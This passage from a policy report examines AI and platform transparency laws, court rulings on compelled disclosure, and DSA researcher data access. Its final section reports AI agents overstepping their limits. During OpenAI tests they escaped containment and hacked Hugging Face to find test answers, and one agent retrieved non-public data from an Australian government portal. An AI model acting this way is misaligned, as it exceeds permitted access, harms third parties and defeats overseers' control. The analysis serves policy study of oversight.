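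The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement to report on these categories probably failed because California could have asked for less. For instance, the state could require companies to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. Smith didn't say that such a law would be constitutional, but the example implies that requiring companies to hand over evidence may burden speech less than requiring them to interpret it.

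*X Corp.* is a serious obstacle to laws that make companies explain their views on controversial speech, but it doesn't establish that transparency laws in general are unconstitutional. The ruling was preliminary, and California didn't argue that its reporting requirement could pass strict scrutiny. The panel also left open whether a state may require companies to disclose their terms of service and how they enforce them, if the disclosures don't have to mention particular categories of speech.

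In August 2024, a month before *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit blocked another Californian reporting duty in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. That law required online services to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful but lawful material. According to AEI, an American think tank, the court held that the duty turned businesses into "censors for the State". Both rulings concerned judgements about lawful speech. An AI law that required developers to assess whether their chatbots spread misinformation would be vulnerable for the same reason.

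### xAI's case and trade secrets

The closest test so far for AI companies is xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), including where the datasets came from, who owns them, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain personal data or copyrighted work.

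xAI sued three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Developers' choices of training data could easily qualify. A company might spend years finding out that a particular archive of computer code makes its model much better at programming, and a rival that learned which archive it was could buy the same one and skip the research.

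xAI also relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts recognise trade secrets as property, and publication can destroy their whole value. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that AB 2013 covers models that developers released before the legislature passed it. Those developers couldn't have kept their models out of California to avoid a duty that didn't exist yet.

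On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had mainly discussed AI developers in general and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI will have to explain why it can't do the same.

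Bernal also rejected the free-speech argument at this stage. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that consumers are entitled to consider this information when they choose a model. He saw no sign that California planned to censor models because of their training data. Since xAI hadn't shown that the summaries were non-commercial speech, he applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two tests for commercial speech, and found the law would probably survive it.

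Even so, Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). To block a law at this stage, a company must show that it will probably win, so a possibility was not enough. xAI could still succeed later with better evidence about its datasets.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief it filed in support of relaxed review for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also backed California.

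At a hearing on November 18, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The climate laws are a useful comparison because they require corporate reports that are not adverts and that deal with a politically divisive subject. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had challenged them too, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had refused to block them in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*.

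*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision in xAI's case by November 28. A ruling for California would make it easier to defend laws that require developers to disclose facts about how they build models, but it would not overrule *X Corp.*, which concerned opinions about speech.

The trade-secret objection is weaker when companies can disclose information in confidence instead of publishing it. The FTC Act already bars the FTC from revealing companies' trade secrets, and the DSA lets a platform propose a safer way for researchers to use sensitive data. Companies still have to trust officials and researchers to protect what they receive.

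Cost is a relatively weak argument against the DSA and the FRONTIER Act, because both reserve their heaviest duties for the largest companies, which can afford a yearly audit. AI developers have a stronger complaint when different governments demand slightly different reports about the same model.

### Disclosure without change

Training-data summaries also illustrate the third objection. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings might not find out even if xAI fully complies with AB 2013. The summary may give a dataset's source and the period in which xAI collected it, but Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

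This makes rivals' easy compliance with AB 2013 less reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic may have protected their secrets partly by writing summaries with little information in them, since a company has a strong incentive to disclose as little as the law allows.

The American legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly against mandatory disclosure to consumers. They say that people rarely read loan documents or privacy notices, and often can't use what they do read. Legislators still like disclosure laws because they seem to address a problem and cost the government little.

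Publication can change a company's behaviour only if someone understands the information and can respond in a way that matters to the company. Suppose a developer publishes a loose safety framework and follows it. If customers still want the best model and no official can demand a better standard, the developer has been transparent without being held to account.

Weak enforcement adds to the problem. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so California's attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law. Mondaq argues that AB 2013's force depends on whether the attorney general's office has the will and expertise to enforce it.

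But this objection doesn't show that governments should stop compelling disclosure. Many people who make it want regulators to have more power, such as the authority to reject a poor safety framework. Disclosure also gives agencies such as the FTC evidence for enforcement, and it may have helped push companion chatbot companies to improve their protections after Australia's regulator questioned them.

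The third objection is also in tension with the first. If disclosure never changed a company's behaviour, officials couldn't use it to press for censorship. But both objections can be right about different laws. A hostile politician may use a report on "misinformation" against the company that published it, while hardly anyone can use a vague training-data summary.

### Three duties under the tests

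An American law might require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents confidentially to a regulator, and give test records to an approved researcher. Courts would not apply the same First Amendment analysis to each duty, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them for frontier AI.

The safety framework would probably cause the most argument about *Zauderer*. A government would say that the framework describes how a company makes and tests a product, much as a training-data summary does. The company could answer that the framework makes it explain how it judges whether a model is dangerous, which is an opinion on a disputed question. In *X Corp.*, the court objected to making companies describe their practices "in language prescribed by the State". A developer that thinks catastrophic AI risk is exaggerated could make the same objection to the FRONTIER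 Act, which requires frameworks to address that risk.

If a court treated the framework as commercial speech, the framework would have a good chance of surviving even *Central Hudson*. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, and customers and investors can use the information. Strict scrutiny would be much harder to pass, because the company could argue that a confidential filing would let the government check its safety work less intrusively. Legislators could reduce this risk by asking what tests the company runs and who can stop a release, not what the company believes about the future of AI. They should also avoid requiring disclosures about misinformation and other lawful speech.

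The confidential incident report looks like the safest disclosure to require. A developer would report that someone stole a model's weights on a certain date, which accounts the thief used and what the company did next. These are facts about an event, and reporting them doesn't require a view on anyone's lawful speech. Because the report isn't public, it creates less reputational pressure and better protects trade secrets. The government also has an obvious reason to need the information quickly, such as warning other companies.

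Keeping disclosures confidential wouldn't by itself make a disclosure rule constitutional. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' lists of major donors because it threatened donors' freedom of association, even though the state had promised to keep the lists private. An incident report shouldn't raise that problem, but some required details could be harder to defend. For example, whether a model "deceived" its developer may depend on how engineers interpret its behaviour. The reporting duty would be easier to defend if it required developers to provide logs and a description of events before conclusions.

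Court rulings on researcher access are the hardest to predict. Handing over existing records doesn't force a company to state an opinion, and the suggestion in *X Corp.* about a sample of removed posts offers some support for requiring access. But the *Zauderer* test came from a case about advertising, and it doesn't clearly apply to a private transfer of records to a scientist. A court might treat the duty as closer to a demand for business records than to compelled speech, or it might hold that choosing what information to share is protected.

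The answer might also depend on what the researcher wants to study. A social media company could argue that data on how it ranks political posts exposes its editorial judgement, which *Moody* protects. An AI developer would have a stronger argument of this kind about records showing why its chatbot refuses to discuss some political subjects than about tests of whether its model can break into a bank's computers.

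Choosing which researchers get access creates a separate risk. If officials approved only projects that suited their politics, rejected applicants could accuse them of viewpoint discrimination. Boasberg found that the State Department had probably discriminated in this way against noncitizen researchers. The scheme would be easier to defend if the criteria were neutral and outside scientists made the decisions. Since Congress hasn't passed PATA, no court has had to decide whether the federal government can compel this kind of access, even for social media.

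## What access to platform data has achieved so far

People who propose copying the DSA or PATA assume that opening platform data does some good. It does so only if researchers get the data and learn something from it, and a company or government then acts on what they learned. Any of these steps can fail. A university can receive a huge dataset and find that half of it is missing, and a company can ignore a well-supported finding or change its product for unrelated reasons.

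The largest studies of non-public data so far came from projects that Meta agreed to. The DSA's procedure for vetted researchers opened in October 2025, but as of mid-September 2026 nobody appears to have obtained data through it. The DSA has had more effect on access to public data, mainly because the European Commission fined X.

### Social Science One

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to share data through a new organisation called Social Science One. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nate Persily, who later supported PATA, designed it to prevent Facebook from influencing the results. Independent academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook couldn't veto papers, though it still prepared the data.

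King and Persily expected the first dataset to take about two months. Facebook spent much longer working out how to release it without exposing individual users, and in August 2019 the foundations threatened to stop funding the project. The full dataset arrived in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times. For each link, it gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by country, age, gender and, for Americans, political leaning.

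To protect users, Facebook applied differential privacy, a method that adds random numbers to the counts so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. This noise mostly cancels out when researchers add up millions of views. But if only 30 Belgian women over 65 saw a false story about vaccines, the noise could be much larger than the true count, and the dataset might show a negative number of views. The data was therefore much better suited to studying broad patterns than small groups.

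A worse problem emerged in September 2021, when Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the dataset's numbers didn't match those in a report Facebook had just published on its most viewed content. Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, because it had included only those whose political leaning it could estimate. It called this a technical error and apologised. People with little interest in politics probably see different news from people who follow it closely, so the omission could have distorted research on political misinformation, one of the main uses of the dataset.

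Researchers had been using the data for a year and a half by then, and Giglietto caught the error only because Facebook had released other figures to compare the data with. Requiring platforms to share data won't solve this problem, because they will still prepare it themselves. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that Victor Alamercery, who works on the DSA at the European Commission, told an event in Paris on November 17, 2026 that researchers would need to check the data against other sources, such as advertising archives, transparency reports and court documents.

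### Meta's election studies

Meta's next large collaboration produced more knowledge. Before the 2020 US election, the company agreed to work with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users who consented to take part. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

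*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) tested the effect of removing personalised ranking. For three months, some users saw the newest posts first while others kept the normal feed. The first group spent much less time on the apps. They also saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that the ranking software had been filtering some of it out. But surveys showed no significant change in their political knowledge or polarisation.

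A second experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their opinions didn't measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes a third experiment, which cut the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by about one-third. This had no measurable effect on their attitudes either.

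The fourth paper was an observational study that used combined data on 208 million American Facebook users and found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false circulated among a very conservative audience.

The three experiments give good evidence of what happens when one person's feed changes for three months and everyone else's stays the same. They can't show what many years of ranked feeds have done to American politics, because politicians and news outlets had adapted to those feeds long before the experiments began. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, nevertheless presented the papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation.

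The first experiment's results also depended on how Facebook ranked the normal feed at the time. After the November vote, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking software to slow the spread of false claims about electoral fraud. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 response in *Science* that the paper had not taken this into account. They estimated that the emergency measures cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. People with the normal feed therefore saw less misinformation than usual for part of the study, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual software protects people from false news better than a newest-first feed does.

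The experiment compared two feeds that people really used in late 2020, so this criticism doesn't invalidate it. But the criticism does mean that the results are a poor guide to other periods. A dated public record of changes to the ranking software would have let readers see the problem at once.

Meta didn't pay the academics, and they had the final say over their papers. But only Meta's employees could handle the raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who was invited to observe the project, considered the research rigorous. He still argued in *Independence by permission* (2023) that the project should not be a model for future collaborations, because Meta had so much influence over how the work was done.

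Meta also decided whether a study would happen. In the same year that it approved these experiments, it stopped its own study with Nielsen of people who left Facebook, allegedly because it disliked the results. A law such as the DSA could help most in cases like this, by letting researchers study questions the company would rather avoid. However, the DSA doesn't clearly let researchers make a company run a new experiment, so it might never produce studies like those of 2020.

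### The first applications for non-public data

Researchers were keen to try compelled access. Ireland supervises 15 of the 25 services that were then in the DSA's strict tier, so between March and May 2025 its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asked 116 researchers about their plans. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) found that 103 of them expected to apply within a year of the procedure opening. They planned to send 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months.

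Their experience with companies' own access schemes helps explain the interest. Of the 27 who had used one, two received all the data they requested, 16 received some and nine received none.

The regulator warned that its figures were only indicative. The survey spread through research networks, so it probably reached people who already cared a lot about data access, and researchers can easily plan to apply before they have seen the forms. Even so, the number of applications fell far short of the survey's figures. By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, national regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms.

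The survey showed some of the reasons. Funding was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 58% of respondents. Only 39% had access to a secure processing environment, which the most sensitive data may require. Another concern, shared by 43%, was that studying the platforms could have legal, personal or safety repercussions. Later events, such as the American visa restrictions, have probably increased that fear.

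A refused request for TikTok data shows how difficult the conditions are to meet. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. The Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok and election risks, so the team had good reason to think its subject counted as a systemic risk.

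Some of the data they requested was public, but faults in TikTok's research API made it hard to collect. They also asked for data that nobody outside the company could see, including posts users had reported, records of people resharing videos outside TikTok, and the internal guidelines for moderators.

The Irish regulator refused the request on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days. It found that the team had failed five of the seven conditions. The applicants had not:

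- proved that they belonged to a research organisation;
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential;
- justified the data and the periods they asked for;
- explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when they did.

All three members of the team worked at Dutch universities, and two had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They failed even the first condition because they had submitted documents that weren't in an official language of Ireland. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the decision fell under Irish law.

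Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance, partly to test the system, and they prepared their application as they would one for a research grant. They now advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also think a heavy burden of proof is appropriate for such sensitive data.

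That is a generous response, but a small nonprofit probably can't assemble such a team for every application, as a large university can. The fault over language was also unrelated to whether the researchers could be trusted. The regulator made this decision, so TikTok never had to say whether it would hand anything over.

### Whether anyone has obtained the data

Public accounts seem to conflict on whether regulators have approved any applications for vetted-researcher access. Vermeulen and Lemoine described AlgorithmWatch as already using such access to study Google's AI Overviews, but Katrin Weller said soon afterwards that regulators had approved no applications. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a commentary by the law firm Matheson from the first half of 2026, also said that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to demand data for a vetted researcher.

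In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism*, published in October 2025, AlgorithmWatch said it had sent the German regulator a request for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the AI summary. It did not say that anyone had approved the request or that it had received any data.

Other reports suggest that it was still waiting. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (May 20, 2026) quoted Alamercery as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access, although regulators were getting closer to granting it. Weller's statement in September comes second-hand, from Bruns's notes on her talk, but her institute advises applicants, so she had reason to know. Vermeulen and Lemoine most likely treated a pending request as access.

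An approval may have followed since then. Alliancy's report on Alamercery's talk in November describes how the procedure works but mentions no approved project.

Part of the delay came before the portal opened. AlgorithmWatch filed its first request, about chatbots and the June 2024 European Parliament elections, on February 17, 2024, when the DSA's access rules were supposed to start working. The Commission had not yet written the detailed procedure, so the group waited 20 months before it could apply properly, by which time the elections were over.

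Nobody can yet point to a harm that vetted researchers discovered. That isn't enough to conclude that vetted access doesn't work, because the rules are new, regulators are still writing guidance, and careless approvals could have exposed people's private data or given companies an easy case to win in court. But a country that copies the procedure now would be adopting something largely untested.

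### X and public data

The DSA's right to public data has a longer record, because it has applied since 2023. It led to the first fine under the law, the €120 million penalty on X in December 2025. The Commission found that X's paid blue tick misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that the company had obstructed researchers. The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine.

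The Commission interviewed or exchanged information with more than 20 researchers and experts, according to Marsh and Seiling. It found that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed their applications badly, limited how much data they could collect, and banned them from collecting public data themselves. It found no breach in how long X gave researchers access.

The reasoning behind the decision became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published it as part of its campaign against the DSA. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that X had approved just under 5% of researchers' requests. X had rejected people who couldn't prove beyond doubt that the data they wanted was useful only for studying systemic risks. The Commission replied that researchers don't have to show that the data has no other use.

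The decision also clarified parts of Article 40(12). It treated a wait of more than two months as "undue delay". Under the decision, eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking first, and a platform can't forbid this in its terms of service. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or reject people because of where they work or live. Researchers can now cite this reasoning to other companies, but X has challenged the decision in court and a judge could reject parts of it.

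X's first proposals for fixing the problems were inadequate, according to Samuel. On July 15, 2026, the Commission accepted a revised plan. X agreed to offer free API access and to change its terms to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. It also promised to process applications much faster and stop sending applicants unnecessary questions.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on the plan on June 15. It called the proposed changes partially adequate but said the audit measures and the plan as a whole were insufficient to fix the breaches, The Brussels Times reported. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider when carrying it out. X has six months to make the changes. An outside auditor will then check them, and X must follow all of the auditor's recommendations.

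The outcomes of researchers' applications will be the most useful test. LK Seiling of the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project that helps researchers use the law, tracks applications by collecting applicants' correspondence with platforms. When Samuel wrote about the plan at the end of July, the tracker had recorded no case of X granting a researcher direct access. X either rejected the applicants or sent them standard questions, and in several cases X met each answer with more questions.

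That record mostly describes X before it had to change, so it can't show whether the remedies work. It also relies on researchers who chose to report their experiences, and unsuccessful applicants may be more likely to do so. But the Commission's own figure of under 5% suggests the tracker was roughly right.

According to conference notes on snurb.info, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters of those it received. This difference suggests that poor applications weren't the main reason for X's rejections. But TikTok's approval doesn't guarantee good data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call its research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", which is one reason they tried to get some of TikTok's public posts through the procedure meant for non-public data.

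Researchers can also seek public data through the courts. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that studies elections, access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* explains that the ruling treats Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce themselves, and lets them sue in the country where they are based. A court can order access for a particular applicant, which the Commission doesn't do. Few academics have the money or time to sue a company of X's size, but one successful case may make companies more careful about refusing others.

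### The database of moderation decisions

Anyone can see some of the data collected under the DSA without applying for access. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must usually tell the user why. All but the smallest platforms must also send these "statements of reasons" to a public database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. The database now holds more than 45 billion decisions, according to Alliancy.

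Each record is a form with fields such as the type of restriction, the rule the post broke, and whether software detected it. Researchers can use these records to count how often each platform reports taking different kinds of action. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) analysed 131 million records from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency, but also that the form left companies a great deal of discretion over what to report.

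This discretion makes platforms hard to compare. If two apps remove the same racist video, one might record it as illegal hate speech, while the other records only a breach of its terms of service and chooses a vague category. Anyone who counted hate speech in the database would think that the first app had a bigger problem or took it more seriously, and either conclusion could be wrong.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They checked whether the records made sense and whether they matched the companies' own transparency reports. Many did not, and X's records had the most inconsistencies. These findings can help a regulator decide where to start asking questions, but they are more informative about the quality of the platforms' reporting than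 about the quality of their moderation.

The database doesn't include the posts. A researcher may learn that an app removed a video on a certain day after its software flagged it as hate speech, but can't watch the video to see whether the software was right. The database also leaves out everything the company decided to keep up or never noticed, so it can't show how common harmful posts are, what share of them a platform misses, or how many people saw them before they came down. Researchers would need samples of posts and exposure data to answer those questions.

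### Changes in company conduct

Enforcement of the access rules has changed what some companies promise. Besides X's plan, the Commission has accepted commitments on data access from the shopping site AliExpress, according to its article on the May roundtable. These changes matter, but they concern how companies treat researchers and don't show that a feed has become safer for a teenager or that fewer people see false stories about an election.

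The Commission claims wider improvements, including better protection for minors and more ways to opt out of personalised advertising. According to Bruns, Weller thought it was still unclear whether the DSA had produced good outcomes. If these improvements are real, they probably result more from the DSA's other duties and the threat of fines than from research with platform data.

One of the clearest cases in which outside scrutiny may have changed a platform required no special access to data. Google claimed that its AI Overviews would not appear for political topics, but AlgorithmWatch found them in September 2025 when it searched for information about the German government. Several wrongly named Olaf Scholz as the current chancellor. AlgorithmWatch and other organisations complained to the German regulator, and by late October AlgorithmWatch found that such summaries appeared less often.

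AlgorithmWatch admits that Google may have had another reason for the change. AlgorithmWatch could test the answers because anyone can type a question into a search engine, but it could not find out why Google changed them or how many people had read the wrong ones. It also could not tell how many readers the summaries had taken from news sites, so it asked for Google's internal figures.

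## Whether platform-style data would reveal the dangers of frontier AI

Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions, but only the company knows how many people received a wrong answer. Social media researchers have the same problem. Chatbots and social networks also both record what people do, adapt to them and restrict some content, and outsiders can rarely tell why the software produced a particular result. Appel considers the differences between them mostly a matter of degree, but her comparison concerns content moderation, so it leaves out what a model does in a laboratory before the public can use it. The analogy is easier to judge by asking, for each danger, which records would reveal it and who could get them.

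### Harms to people who use chatbots

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had recently reported 800 million weekly users, so these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The company also tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By OpenAI's own standards, 91% of the new model's answers were acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version.

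Outsiders can't check these figures without knowing what OpenAI counts as a sign of suicidal intent and seeing some of the conversations its software flagged and some it didn't. They would also need the test transcripts, because the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Even then, as with studies of heavy Instagram users, the figures wouldn't show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less likely to harm themselves. Comparing users who received the updated model with users who still had the old one would give better evidence, but only OpenAI could run that experiment.

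Persuasion is easier to study from outside. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to each person and using larger models mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

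The experiments show that a chatbot could influence voters, but not whether any company has trained its chatbot to do so. To find out, a researcher would need the company's training goals, the chatbot's standing instructions and a dated record of changes to both. Statistics on how often people discuss elections with the chatbot would show how many voters it might influence. Some of these records are created before release, so data on users alone would not be enough.

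Errors about the news are the easiest of these harms to observe. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, missing, misleading or wrong sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

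However, the broadcasters chose the questions, and real users may ask easier ones. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, which is a reason to want independent checks. A researcher with access to company records could sample real questions, weighted by how often people ask them, and see which web pages the chatbot used for its answers. The company could also report how many people saw a wrong answer about an election before it corrected the mistake.

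### Two break-ins during tests

The public doesn't use a model that is still under test, so its failures may leave no trace in a company's user statistics. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet, but they got onto it anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

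Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models had caused it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including how secure the test environment was, how the models differed from public ones, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

OpenAI answered the last question in a technical report on August 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents, and the people on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents going online without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

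The most useful records here would have been the alert, the earlier observations and the reasons for letting the test continue. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI limited their review to July 7–13, which excluded the June decision.

The Australian case took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On June 19, local time, the agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes this data as aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

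OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, after reviewing old test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On September 10, OpenAI emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19. OpenAI said it had spent the time before the email validating the facts. At a parliamentary hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

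### What each law would have disclosed

The table assumes that all four laws were in force and that the strict tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA) already applied to ChatGPT. For the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) and the FRONTIER Act, it uses the versions their sponsors introduced.

| Case | Article 40 of the DSA | PATA | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in distress | Statistics, experiments and possibly conversations, to approved researchers about four to eight months after they apply | Nothing, because ChatGPT falls outside its definition of a platform | Nothing, because the harm is not "catastrophic" | A report to the AI Office on an individual case of death or serious harm to health, without undue delay |
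| Political persuasion | Experiments on users, and possibly instructions and training goals, to approved researchers on the same timetable | Nothing about ChatGPT | Probably nothing | Possibly an assessment of harmful manipulation, to the AI Office around the model's release |
| Wrong answers about news or elections | Real questions, sources used and numbers of readers, to approved researchers on the same timetable | Nothing about ChatGPT; data on Grok's public replies on X, to approved researchers with no fixed deadline | Nothing | Probably nothing unless the AI Office asks |
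| Hugging Face breach | Probably nothing | Nothing | A confidential report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, if the breach counted as a loss of control | A report to the AI Office without undue delay, if the duty covers the test |
| Australian portal | Probably nothing | Nothing | The same confidential report, if the incident counted as a loss of control | Probably nothing, because the known harm was limited and outside the EU |

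The row on users in distress shows that platform law can help establish how common a harm is. A report to the AI Office about one suicide might explain what went wrong in that case, but not how often ChatGPT gives similar advice. Researchers could use data obtained under Article 40 to find out. The slow timetable for getting that data is also less of a problem here, because the harm is ongoing. A team that applied in January 2027, when OpenAI's duties begin, might not get data until the summer, but it would probably still find plenty of these conversations to study.

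Researchers' data requests could not have provided an early warning about the Australian portal, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about the break-in and so no researcher could have asked for the records. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report it. If the 72 hours began when OpenAI documented the incident, the Commerce Department would have had a report by about August 15, almost four weeks before Australia got its email. American officials would then have had to decide whether to warn Australia.

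But a reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's record of it, because companies can report only what they notice. To shorten that delay, a law would need to require good monitoring, and someone would need to check that it works. The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers could do that checking, although they would visit too rarely to catch each incident as it happened.

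The company would also have to agree that the incident was reportable. OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't lost control, because the agent was doing research it had been assigned, though by unintended means. An Australian agency at first classed the incident as "low" impact, and OpenAI might have done the same and decided not to report it.

Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said the July breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Yet the bill's incident reports would be confidential. Hugging Face told the public more, and sooner, than the bill would have required.

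### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA and the AI Act define "systemic risk" differently. ChatGPT's conversations with suicidal users and its wrong answers about candidates easily fit the DSA's definition. But neither harm depends on the advanced capabilities that the AI Act's definition requires, and a weaker model might well give worse answers.

The Hugging Face breach fits the AI Act's definition better. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists cyber offences and AI acting outside human control among the risks that developers must address. The breach involved both, but it didn't depend on ChatGPT having millions of users. The Commission could have fined OpenAI for ignoring the dangers of ChatGPT's search function and still learned nothing about the test.

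Political persuasion can fall under both laws, since harmful manipulation is another of the AI Act's risks. But the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that training methods affect persuasion more than model size does. If so, a fairly small model could be very persuasive and still fall below the AI Act's computing threshold. The DSA would cover that model if it ran inside a popular service.

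A company may not have to report an event that reveals a systemic risk. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by results such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent escaped but did no damage, the event could reveal a grave risk without meeting this definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches but no obvious deadline for misbehaviour that causes no concrete harm.

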